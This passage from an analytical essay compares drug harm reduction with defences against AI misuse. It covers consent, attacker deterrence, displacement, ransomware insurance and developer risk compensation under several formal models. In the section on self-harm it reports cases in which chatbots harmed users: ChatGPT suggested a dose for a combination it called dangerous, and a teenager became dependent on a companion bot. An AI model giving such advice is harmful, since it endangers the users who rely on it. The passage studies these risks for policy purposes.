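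Addiction does not remove all control. Most people who become addicted eventually stop, many of them without formal treatment. Programmes that reward negative drug tests with vouchers also help people abstain, which suggests that cravings can be resisted. Some of the lost freedom results from prohibition rather than from the drug, as when a heroin user spends much of the day finding money for the next dose. Methadone can give that person back control over the day without ending the addiction.

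So addicted users often consent only partially, which weakens steps 1 and 4 of the liberal argument but not the duty to keep them alive. Even partial consent is more than the victims of an AI attack have given. A hospital patient, for example, has not agreed to a company releasing a model that helps attackers.

### Harm reduction during COVID-19

The pandemic is a useful comparison because people who took risks could infect others who had been careful. In her 2021 essay, Szalavitz described an outdoor jazz party in New York where guests had to show proof of vaccination or a recent negative test, and also wear masks unless they were seated, eating or drinking. She thought the mask rule was excessive for people who had proved they were vaccinated. But she recommended masks for everyone in crowded, poorly ventilated indoor spaces, where people didn't know who was vaccinated.

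She argued that people give up on rules that demand constant caution. The psychologist Alan Marlatt had observed this among smokers and drinkers, and called it the *abstinence violation effect*. Someone who breaks a strict rule once may decide that the effort has failed and abandon all restraint. Luis Palacios-Jimenez, a drug counsellor, saw the same pattern during the AIDS epidemic among gay men, some of whom stayed celibate for months and then had unprotected sex.

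This argument rests on the claim that milder rules would protect the public better because people would keep to them, not on a right to take risks. Testing that claim requires comparing infections under strict and mild rules, and Szalavitz gives no figures for this. She mentions a study in which compliance with the strictest restrictions was twice as high in the countries with the most public trust, so strict rules may work better in some places than in others. Her leniency towards the party guests also depended on their proof of vaccination, whereas harm reduction services for drug users usually ask for no such proof of good behaviour.

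Applied to AI, this version of harm reduction would support defences insofar as they make the public safer. It would also allow conditions on developers, such as safety tests before release.

Philosophers have extended harm reduction to other conduct that hurts people or animals who never agreed to it. Joseph Heath suggests it for racist attitudes. *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* applies a related principle to eating meat and manual driving, but that principle concerns harmful practices that people can replace, for instance with cultivated meat or self-driving cars. It is therefore closer to restricting a dangerous capability than to protecting people while others continue to use it.

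### AI users who harm themselves

The drug analogy works better for harms that fall mainly on people who chose to use AI. In one such case, which itself involved drugs, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 whether Xanax would relieve the nausea he felt after taking kratom, a plant-based drug. ChatGPT described the combination as dangerous but then suggested a dose. Nelson died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his system, and his parents sued OpenAI the following year. Over the 18 months covered by his chat logs, he had come to see ChatGPT as his best friend.

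Dependence on companion chatbots also raises a problem of consent. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot made by Character.AI. A child's choice doesn't carry the same weight as an adult's. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over his death to proceed, and treated the app as a product whose maker could be liable for defects in its design.

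Individual cases cannot show how common such harm is. By December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had written to 13 AI companies about harm from chatbots, citing at least six deaths. A 2026 Kaiser Family Foundation poll found that about a third of American adults had used chatbots for information about physical health in the past year. These figures don't give a rate of harm, and the lawsuits have not yet established what caused the deaths. There seems to be no published research on where people go when a chatbot refuses a question about drugs, or whether they end up better or worse off.

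One proposal in American legal scholarship would hold chatbots to the duties that courts have imposed on pharmacists. Several cases suggest what these duties might be:

- In *Happel v. Wal-Mart*, a pharmacist overrode a computer alert about a customer's allergy. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn, because it already had the information.
- In *Cottam v. CVS*, a pharmacy supplied a warning that left out a significant side effect. The Massachusetts court held that a pharmacy which takes on the job of informing customers must do so completely and accurately.
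- In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin*, the Indiana Supreme Court held that pharmacists must stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs when customers use them up unreasonably fast.

A chatbot designed along these lines would warn people about a dangerous combination of drugs, based on what they had already told it. It would refuse to suggest a dose and would refer them to poison control. But it would still answer other questions about drugs, since people who get a blanket refusal may ask strangers on a forum instead.

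Advice on taking a drug more safely is much closer to needle exchange than most defences against AI misuse are. The person asking for advice also takes the drug, and the adviser tries to reduce the danger without demanding abstinence. If careful advice made some people bolder, they would bear most of the added risk themselves. Even here, consent depends on good information, so someone who takes a drug after a misleading answer hasn't fully accepted the risk.

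The proposal changes the model's answers, so it counts as capability restriction rather than societal adaptation. A corresponding defence outside the model would be a better-staffed poison-control service.

### Who chooses and who suffers

Sorting harms by who chooses the risk and who suffers from it is more informative than comparing drugs with AI as a whole.

| Who chooses the risk | The chooser suffers | Other people suffer |
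|---|---|---|
| User | An adult follows a chatbot's advice and takes a dangerous mixture of drugs | An employee lets a model handle work email, and it sends customers' private records to a stranger |
| Attacker | A criminal infects his own computer with malware that a model wrote | A criminal uses a model to steal an arms manufacturer's files |
| Developer | A company's own model deletes its research data | A company releases a model that helps an attacker cut a hospital's power |

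Drug harm reduction is mainly about users who endanger themselves, but it also covers users who endanger others, as when someone passes on an infected needle. Societal adaptation to AI is mainly about users who endanger others, though the chatbot cases show that AI users can harm themselves too. The two policies therefore differ in degree here. The people exposed to AI misuse also overlap with those who benefit from AI, since many of them use AI models themselves.

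The difference still affects how we should add up gains and losses. Someone who takes more drugs because naloxone is available gets both the pleasure and most of the added danger, and can decide whether the pleasure is worth the danger. When a company takes more risk because hospitals have better defences, the company gets the extra profit and the patients get the extra danger. The total gains can exceed the total losses, as in the earlier numerical example, but the people harmed never agreed to the exchange. A large profit for the company doesn't make it acceptable to them, though compensation or democratic approval might.

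Some utilitarians would reject this distinction and count only the total. They could point out that governments build roads knowing that some people will die on them. But most people endangered by traffic also use the roads, and they can vote for governments that make roads safer. Patients have much less influence over an AI company's decision to release a model.

If a defence makes a developer less careful, it should be judged by whether other people end up safer than they would have been without it, and the developer's gain should not count in its favour. Other people can be safer overall while some of them are worse off, for example if a company releases a model worldwide because rich countries are ready for it, even though poorer ones are not.

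## Whether defences encourage attackers

Drug users don't want to overdose, but an attacker wants to cause harm, or wants something he can get only by causing it. A defence that prevents the harm gives him less reason to attack, which is the opposite of moral hazard.

Defences can still fail because attackers can switch targets, keep trying or invent new methods. A few protective measures do reward attackers.

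### The attacker's choice

Suppose an attack is worth V to the attacker if it succeeds and costs him c to attempt, and a defence stops it with probability d. He attacks if

(1 − d)V > c

With V = 100 and c = 60, the attacker attacks an undefended target because he expects to gain 100 at a cost of 60. If a defence stops half of all attempts (d = 0.5), he expects to gain only 50, which is less than the cost, so he doesn't attack. Any d above 0.4 would deter him.

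Risk compensation cancels part of a safeguard's benefit, but here the change in behaviour adds to it, because a defence deters some attackers. If ten criminals would each gain 100 from an attack, and their costs are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, then without a defence nine of them attack and all nine succeed. With a defence that stops half of all attempts (d = 0.5), only the four with costs below 50 still attack, and on average two succeed. Successful attacks therefore fall by more than three-quarters.

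*Deterrence by denial*, a term from military strategy, means discouraging an attack by making it less likely to succeed. The alternative is deterrence by punishment. Bernardi and colleagues class both as avoidance, but defence in their narrower sense, such as a warning on suspicious emails, can also deter by denial once criminals expect it.

Many defences combine denial with punishment. In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), a car thief who fails isn't paid for the car and also goes to jail. If going to jail is as bad for him as losing J, he steals when (1 − d)V − dJ > c. With V = 100, c = 60 and d = 0.3, a thief who faces no punishment expects 70, so he steals. If J is 50, he expects 55, which is less than c, so he doesn't.

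Punishment works poorly on attackers the police can't reach. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that two American laws of 1984, which raised penalties for hostage-taking and offered rewards for information, had no measurable effect on terrorism against Americans. Most attacks happened abroad, other governments were reluctant to extradite suspects, and some terrorists were ready to die. Criminals who attack computers in another country also run little risk of arrest, so defenders probably have to rely more on denial against them.

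Denial also has limits as a deterrent. If an attacker values success at 10,000 and an attempt costs him 60, only a defence that stops more than 99.4 percent of attempts will deter him. A weaker defence still helps by stopping most of his attempts.

### Displacement

An attacker who gives up on one target may choose another. This *displacement* can leave total harm unchanged even when the defended target is much safer. Some of the best evidence comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police track the car if it is stolen.

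Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack's introduction in American cities in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had the device, so a car with LoJack was no less likely to be stolen than any other, and any fall in thefts benefited all owners in the area. NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that after LoJack arrived, auto theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and the declines could have other causes as well. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices installed in central cities prevented one theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that thieves did not turn to burglary or robbery instead.

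Such a large effect is surprising, because only about 2 percent of cars had the device, and so small a risk is a weak deterrent to a single theft. But a chop shop, which dismantles stolen cars for parts, handles many of them. At that rate, a shop that takes in 50 cars has a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, and that car can lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led police to break up 53 chop shops.

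Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack in certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study how thefts changed. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. Comparing protected cars with unprotected ones would have overstated LoJack's effect if thieves had switched to the unprotected cars.

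The risk of theft fell by 48 percent for protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same Ford models rose by about 22 a year in states without LoJack, so roughly a fifth of the averted thefts moved there. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, probably because much of the demand was for the parts of particular cars. His 2008 draft had concluded that most of the averted thefts reappeared in neighbouring states, so it is less certain how many thefts moved than that some did. On the published figures, Mexico still had about 97 fewer thefts a year overall.

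The difference between the two countries follows from the attacker's rule. Suppose V = 100 and c = 60, and half of all targets have a perfect defence. If attackers can't tell which half, they expect 50 from any target, which is less than c, so they attack none of them and the hidden defences protect the undefended targets too. If they can tell, they attack the unprotected half and expect the full 100, so visible defences can endanger unprotected neighbours.

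Whether a defence is hidden or visible also affects how much people spend on it. LoJack's buyers and their insurers received less than a tenth of its total benefit, so too few people bought it. Visible defences can instead lead to collective overspending, as in the "deterrence race" Sandler describes, where each country spends more to send terrorists to somebody else's territory. Sharing intelligence can make this worse if the countries don't also coordinate their defences, because knowing which target the terrorists prefer helps each country deflect them.

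For AI misuse, the arms manufacturer's false documents resemble the hidden tracker. If some companies keep false files on their servers and criminals can't tell which companies do, files stolen from any company become less valuable. Staff training that criminals know about is closer to the Mexican case, because they can send their emails to a less careful supplier instead. Switching targets is probably easier for them than for car thieves, who need a particular model, especially if AI can easily rewrite the messages for a new victim.

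#### Airport metal detectors

Terrorists can choose from more targets and methods than car thieves, and the evidence of displacement is more worrying. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon did the same. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It used a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each type could depend on earlier attacks of every type, and tested whether the numbers shifted when a policy began.

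Metal detectors in airports were associated with 14 fewer skyjackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes and 7 more assassinations. Fortifying American embassies in October 1976 had a similar result. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the compounds increased. Sandler considers these assassinations more harmful to society than the attacks that the fortifications prevented.

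Adding up the airport figures doesn't show that detectors caused five extra attacks per quarter. Detectors also coincided with fewer threats and diplomatic incidents, and a study built around one starting date can't easily separate their effect from other changes in terrorism at the time. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley of five studies of airport security. The review found about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant effect on the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they provide little independent confirmation of one another.

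Other criminologists expect less displacement. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, cite a long tradition of crime research in which displacement is "far from inevitable" and depends on the type of incident. Sometimes protection even reduces crime against targets it was not meant to cover, as LoJack did in the United States. According to Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

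Displacement probably varies with how easily the attacker can get what he wants some other way. A thief who needs parts for a Ford has few alternatives, while someone who wants publicity for a political cause has many. For the latter, Sandler recommends policies that reduce his money and manpower, which should lower attacks of every type.

### Persistence

Some attackers need to succeed only once. After the IRA narrowly failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it told the British government in a letter that "we have only to be lucky once." If every attempt has the same chance p of success, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, or 2 when p is 0.5 and 20 when p is 0.05. A defence that stops 95 percent of attempts may therefore only delay someone willing to keep trying.

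He is willing to keep trying only if V is greater than c/p, his average cost per success, which is the original rule in another form. With V = 100 and c = 60, twenty attempts would cost 1,200, so he won't start. If an attempt costs only 1, he spends 20 to gain 100, and defenders would have to stop more than 99 percent of his attempts before he gave up.

AI can offset a defence by letting attackers make more attempts. A criminal who writes each phishing email by hand might send 100 a year. If a defence reduces each email's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05, his expected successes fall from 50 to 5. If an AI system then lets him send 1,000 a year, they rise back to 50. The defence is still worth having, because without it about 500 of those 1,000 emails would succeed.

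Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, suggests that cheaper attempts at familiar attacks could do a good deal of harm. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports that most incidents begin with stolen login details, which criminals get by established methods such as phishing. It attributes the recent growth of ransomware to the way negotiations go, not to new forms of attack. An AI system would not have to invent anything to make these criminals more productive. This is an inference from how the crime works, since the study did not measure AI's contribution.

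The simple formula is too pessimistic if failed attempts are dangerous for the attacker. Suppose each attempt carries a 10 percent chance of arrest. When p is 0.5, he has a five-in-six chance of succeeding before the police catch him. When p is 0.05, that chance falls to one in three, because he is likely to need more attempts. Failed attempts also give defenders information that may help them stop the next one. Both risks are much smaller for an attacker who is safe abroad and can try thousands of organisations at once.

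### Adaptation by attackers

Attackers can also respond by changing their methods. Sandler describes barriers such as metal detectors as static measures that invite terrorists to find a way around them, and some did so by using weapons the machines couldn't detect. He adds that news reports let other groups copy a successful method without having to develop it themselves.

An organisation that can restore its files from backups has less reason to pay a ransom. Ransomware criminals have responded by trying to find and delete the backups, and most now also steal the data and threaten to publish it, which puts pressure even on a victim that can restore everything. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues found in *Ransomware Economics* that victims whose data had been stolen paid ransoms between 4.4 and 5.5 times larger, depending on the estimate.

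Even so, backups have remained useful. According to the University of Twente's summary of Tom Meurs's doctoral research, organisations with recoverable backups are 27 times less likely to pay a ransom. Some of that difference may be because organisations with good backups are better run in other ways. But the difference should be small if criminals had found a way to make backups useless.

Adaptation by attackers is therefore a reason to keep improving defences and to count their full running costs, but not a reason to think that defences encourage attacks. The same is true of persistence and displacement. In all three cases, the attacker is trying to recover a gain that the defence has taken away.

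### Remedies that pay the attacker

Ransom payments are an exception, because they limit the harm to the victim by giving the attacker what he wants. Insurance that reimburses a ransom can raise V by making victims more likely to pay or by making them pay more.

In the earlier example, a defence with d = 0.5 deterred the attacker when V was 100 and c was 60. If insurance raises the average ransom by a factor of 2.8, V becomes 280, his expected gain rises to 140, and he attacks again. Deterring him would now require a defence that stops about 79 percent of attempts, up from 40 percent.

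Such insurance can also harm organisations that don't have it. If a quarter of organisations are insured this way and criminals can't tell which, the average V is 145 and the expected gain is 72.5, still above the cost of 60, so criminals attack everyone. Hidden insurance for some companies therefore makes it more profitable to attack any company, whereas LoJack, which was hidden in some cars, made thieves more cautious with every car.

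*Insurance and ransoms.* The factor of 2.8 comes from *Ransomware Economics*, which analysed 382 attacks, most from Dutch police records and the rest from a company that helps victims respond. Meurs and colleagues modelled first whether the victim paid and then how much. Backups and the use of an outside response company mattered most for whether victims paid, while insurance affected the amount.

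Without such a model, insurance looks worse. iHLS's *Higher Cyber Defense Leads to Higher Ransoms* reports unadjusted figures in which 44 percent of insured victims and 24 percent of uninsured ones paid, with average ransoms of €708,000 and €133,016 respectively. That difference in ransoms is more than fivefold, about twice the adjusted estimate, but insured victims may also be richer, and richer victims pay larger ransoms.

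Meurs and colleagues (2025) examined a larger set of 481 incidents from the same Dutch sources, along with 237 negotiation transcripts, and found no evidence that insurance makes victims more likely to pay. The think tank RUSI had reached a similar conclusion in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), based on a year of interviews and workshops. The 65 professionals interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) disagreed about whether insured victims pay more often. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the criminals have stolen sensitive data.

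This evidence gives insurers a fairly good reply to the charge that they encourage payment. They can add that they help victims judge whether they can recover without paying, negotiate lower demands, and pay for expert help. RUSI also found growing evidence that insurers were raising minimum security standards, particularly among smaller firms. Better security raises d, which could offset some of the increase in V, though insurance might also make customers less careful.

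But the reply concerns how often victims pay, and attackers also care how much they pay. Criminals sometimes find a victim's insurance policy during the break-in and use it to set their demand. SecurityWeek's account of the RUSI report confirms this, while noting that claims of criminals deliberately targeting insured organisations were overstated. Insurance can still make attacks more profitable, even if criminals don't know who is insured when they choose their victims.

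Kidnap insurance offers a possible solution. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* explains that kidnap insurers keep ransoms down by controlling negotiations and not competing on terms that could destabilise the market. Cyber insurers have found it harder to agree on common standards, and the 2023 report concluded that they were not "instilling ransom discipline" across their customers.

Governments could try to remove the attackers' reward by banning ransom payments. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites evidence from terrorist kidnappings that concessions lead to substantially more kidnappings, and asks whether organisations that pay ransoms should face penalties. The British government has since proposed banning operators of critical national infrastructure from paying. Other proposals would tax ransom payments or ban insurance for them.

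The case for banning ransom payments is that paying often works for the victim but finances attacks on people who had no part in the decision. In the 2025 study, only 2.5 percent of paying victims never received a key to unlock their files, and another 6.7 percent received one that was late, incomplete or at first unusable. Reinfection affected 3.6 percent of all cases.

The case against a ban on ransom payments is that some victims have no good alternative to paying. Of 41 British victims interviewed in an earlier study, eight had paid, mainly to avoid bankruptcy. A ban would help future victims only if criminals believed that most organisations would obey it, and until then it could leave a hospital without its records while the attacks continued. Computer Weekly's report on Meurs's research includes a warning that a ban would probably do society more harm than good.

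None of these studies measured the effect of a ban, and the figures on payments are hard to interpret. One cryptocurrency-tracing company estimated that ransom payments fell from $766 million in 2021 to $457 million in 2022, and attributed the drop to victims refusing to pay rather than to fewer attacks. A later estimate for 2023 was $1.1 billion. One year of lower income evidently did not drive the criminals out of business, though a lasting fall might.

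There are less drastic ways to reduce V. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) argues that victims will stop paying if restoring their systems is much cheaper than the ransom, and considers backups and decryption tools as ways to achieve this. Insurance could also help if it covered lost business and recovery costs but not the ransom, because victims could then better afford to refuse. The problem is therefore limited to remedies that send money to the attacker, and does not extend to a compensation fund for victims of AI-assisted fraud or a generator that keeps a hospital running.

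### Defensive tools that attackers can reuse

Some defences give attackers useful knowledge or equipment. Software that finds weaknesses in a company's network can help an intruder as well as the company. Publishing a flaw lets users repair it, but criminals also learn where to look. Such help lowers c or raises the chance of success against anyone who has not yet made the repair.

Whether publication does more good than harm depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose 1,000 organisations have the same flaw and one criminal knows about it. Publication leads 900 of them to fix it, but now ten criminals know. Each can attack the remaining 100 organisations, so there are still 1,000 possible pairings of criminal and victim. If 950 organisations fix the flaw, the number falls to 500, but if only 500 do, it rises to 5,000.

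AI might help a company find and repair flaws sooner, but it might also help criminals exploit published flaws before slower organisations react. Bernardi and colleagues list AI-enhanced cyber defence and information-sharing networks among the ways to protect critical infrastructure, and an attacker who gained access to either could find it useful. These risks are one argument for giving defenders a tool before releasing it to the general public.

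A bank may make crime easier by publishing a flaw in its software or by having its insurer pay a ransom. The first problem is solved if other organisations repair the flaw quickly, and the second if the bank has a way to recover without paying. Most other defences raise neither problem. A hospital's backup generator doesn't help a criminal attack the next hospital, and neither does training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

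## How defences could lead developers to release riskier models

An AI developer benefits from releasing a model, but not when a criminal uses it to black out a hospital. A defence that makes such attacks less attractive to criminals may therefore also weaken the developer's incentive to be careful.

The worry has four steps:

1. Defences lower the harm that society can expect from each release.
2. The developer feels part of that harm as a cost, through liability, reputation, regulation or conscience, so its own expected cost falls too.
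3. Some releases that it would have delayed, limited or cancelled become worthwhile.
4. People outside the company bear most of the harm from those extra releases.

Step 2 applies only to a company that could pay the damages if it lost a lawsuit. Lawsuits don't deter a company that is too poor to pay, which lawyers call "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof.

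Whether the extra releases in step 3 do more harm than the defence prevents depends on how many models the company had been holding back. Suppose it could release ten models, earning 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each would do 200 of harm to other people and cost the company a fifth of that, or 40. The company releases the six models that earn more than 40, and total harm is 1,200. A defence then halves the harm from each model, so each costs the company only 20 and it releases eight. Total harm falls to 800. It would have fallen to 600 if the company had still released only six, so the two extra releases cancel a third of the defence's benefit.

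Now suppose each model would do 450 of harm. The company feels 90 of that, so it releases only its most profitable model. If the same defence halves the harm from each model, the company feels 45 and releases six models, which together do 1,350. The defence works just as well as before and the company is no more selfish. Total harm triples because fear of the consequences had been stopping the company from releasing nine of its ten models, and the defence reduces that fear.

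Stafford, Trager and Dafoe would call this response "risk compensation". Their preliminary paper on technology races between states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), reserves "moral hazard" for cases where the harm shifts to somebody else. Moral hazard could arise if a public fund compensated victims of AI-assisted fraud and the developer no longer had to. The fund would not prevent any fraud, so any extra releases it prompted would add to the number of victims.

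### A laboratory that chooses its own risk

Trammell's model has one AI laboratory and no competitors. People outside the laboratory first do an amount of safety work, S. The laboratory then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The laboratory's utility is zero if the system causes a catastrophe and C + k if it doesn't. The constant k is how much better life without the AI system is than the catastrophe, so it is positive for anyone who would rather have no AI than be killed by it.

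The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The laboratory's expected utility is this chance multiplied by what it gets if all goes well:

e^(−C/S)(C + k)

A little more capability raises the second term by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the first by a proportion 1/S. The laboratory keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. So it chooses

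C = S − k

or no AI at all if S is below k. Putting this choice back into the formula gives the chance of survival:

e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, this chance *falls* as S rises. The table shows the results for k = 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Laboratory's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
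| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.07 |

If the laboratory left its system alone, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 61 to 78 percent. Instead, the laboratory triples the system's capability, and survival falls to 47 percent. As in the λ model, the safeguard backfires because the response is more than proportional.

The laboratory gains at every step, and so would anyone who valued capability and survival exactly as it does. One reader of Trammell's work thought that many safety researchers share those values and disagree with the laboratories mainly about how large the risks are. Trammell suspected that their preferences also differ, for instance over how much the distant future matters. The case of a hospital patient with no stake in the company is simpler, because more capability puts the patient in more danger and may bring little in return.

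#### What the result depends on

The result holds only if k is positive. If k is zero, the chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work people do. If k is −1, meaning the laboratory considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises the chance of survival from 22 to 29 percent. Such a laboratory takes large risks to begin with, but does not increase them in proportion to extra safety. Safety work can undo the caution of a laboratory with a positive k, which starts out more careful because it has something to protect.

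The result also holds only if capability has no upper limit. Suppose the laboratory cannot profitably use capability above 3. It reaches this limit when S is 4, and any further safety work only improves the chance of survival. That chance returns to its earlier 61 percent when S is 6 and rises to 69 percent when S is 8. Trammell thinks this U-shaped pattern is typical, and aviation seems to have followed it. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anybody would fly and fewer planes would crash. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements made each flight much safer, because flying recklessly could gain passengers little more than a slightly earlier arrival.

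The third assumption is about the levels of capability at which safety work helps. In the formula, doubling S lets the laboratory double C at the same risk, so safety work acts like a reduction in the risk that each unit of capability adds. Safety work that makes a modest system much safer but does little for a very powerful one would instead give the laboratory a reason to keep its system modest.

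Trammell doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large for AI. He expects extra risk-taking to cancel only part of the safety gain in most cases, because researchers usually find that safety measures do some good. He adds that people take time to respond, so the safety gain stays intact until they do. His tentative example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. It makes models more reliable, which may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones.

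#### Putting defences into the model

In Trammell's model, S stands for work that makes the AI system itself safer. To apply the model to societal adaptation, we have to redefine S as defences outside the system, such as a bank's fraud controls or a hospital's backup power. This change is fairly natural, since Bernardi and colleagues also take capability and diffusion as given when they define adaptation. But the rest of the model doesn't fit misuse as well.

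In the model, a catastrophe ruins the laboratory along with everyone else. But a company whose AI helps a phishing gang usually survives. The equivalent of catastrophe for the company would be a scandal or lawsuit big enough to destroy it, and many people could be harmed without that happening. As in the λ model, a company that bears very little of the harm has little restraint to begin with, so a defence can't reduce it much.

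Many defences also fail to meet the third assumption. Training employees to recognise fraudulent emails may work well against messages from today's models but poorly against those from a much better impersonator. A developer that understood this would gain little freedom to release the better model. Other defences might work at any level of capability. A backup generator can supply power however skilled the attacker who caused the outage, though a skilled attacker might disable the generator too.

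The company's response depends on what it believes about the defences. If the defences are really at 2 but the company believes they have risen to 4, it chooses a capability of 3 and survival falls from 61 to 22 percent. A company could make this mistake if it read that a government had announced a programme to protect hospitals but didn't know how many hospitals had done anything. Another reader of Trammell's work suggested publicising cases where a safety effort has achieved less than people think, which would be useful for defences too.

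### Whether developers are holding back

Another reader raised what is probably the most important objection, which is that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint". Developers must be achieving much less than they could if they ignored safety, because otherwise they have no caution for defences to weaken. The reader didn't think AI developers were showing such restraint, and thought it plausible that they never would. In that case, safety work reduces risk without prompting developers to take more.

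In the model, with S at 2 and k at 1, the laboratory chooses a capability of 1. Doubling S then lowers survival from 61 to 47 percent if the laboratory can profit from more capability, but raises it to 78 percent if 1 is the most it can profitably use. An observer who saw only the laboratory's choice before the change couldn't tell which would happen. They would also need to know what it would release if it faced no risk.

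Trammell largely agreed about the present, when he thought safety concerns were not holding developers back much because their systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He disagreed about the future, when technology might let a developer build a system that offers utopia if it works but carries a large risk of disaster. That developer might hold back a great deal, and would then respond strongly to anything that made the system seem safer.

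This reply seems right, but it means the objection to defences applies only if developers are careful, which most people would want them to be. Defences reduce the harm from reckless releases that would happen anyway. They might also make careful developers less careful, though those developers would be starting from a safer position. Advocates of adaptation who say that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever anyone does are in effect assuming little restraint, so they have little reason to fear risk compensation. It is a problem for people who want both strong defences and cautious developers, as Bernardi and colleagues do.

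The same reader added that, even among cautious developers, the main danger would come from the one least worried about the risk, since it would press ahead while the others waited. A lot of safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are, which makes such an outlier less likely. Buying a generator as a defence doesn't help with this, but some other work on defences could. If a hospital hires experts to attack its own network with a new model, it learns what the model can do and can tell the developer.

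### Competition between developers

A laboratory with rivals has another reason to take risks, because caution may let a competitor win. Stafford and colleagues model this as a race between two states to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state's knowledge grows by chance from level 1 to level 3, and at level 3 the state can use the technology without danger. Before then it can wait or use the most capable version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also choose a less capable version that it understands better. If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1, which they call *enmity*.

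In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each use of the less capable version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. What happens depends on the risk of the most capable version:

- Above about 20 percent, both states can settle on never using the most capable version while it is dangerous.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, they use it if the state that was behind catches up.
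- Below about 17 percent, each uses the most capable version it can build at every stage of the race.

So when a safety improvement cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent, the states go from avoiding the most dangerous option to using it whenever they can, and the overall chance of disaster rises. One state's recklessness also puts pressure on the other. Past that point, further improvements always help, because neither state can become any more reckless. Stafford and colleagues concentrate on the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so these are the most hopeful outcomes the model allows. They conclude that when competitors are not using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

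More enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it does make a safety improvement more likely to help, because bitter rivals are probably using the riskiest version already. Friendlier rivals show more restraint, so a safety improvement can lead them to take more risk. This result matches the objection to Trammell's model and holds for several states as well as for two.

A race between states for military advantage differs from a race between companies for customers. Stafford and colleagues also found the same pattern when a disaster hurts mainly the state that caused it, but in both versions the racers suffer, whereas the main victims of misuse are typically people outside the race. In their example, only the most capable version becomes safer. A defence that worked better against less capable systems would make the cautious choice more attractive, and Stafford and colleagues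 suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a less potent version safer, so that states use it instead.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a model in which developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster. A developer that doesn't bear the full risk may put too little into safety. If a disaster happens, the winner loses the prize and also suffers further harm. Even if defences eliminated that further harm, the winner would still have a reason to be careful, as long as a disaster took away the prize. This incentive is weaker for misuse, because a company whose model was used to write phishing emails can go on selling it.

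How developers compete also matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people). In the model, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Competition is already pushing these firms further than they would like, so they may have little restraint left for a defence to weaken. This last point is an inference from the model, which concerns how firms divide their resources between speed and safety.

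#### How likely is a reversal?

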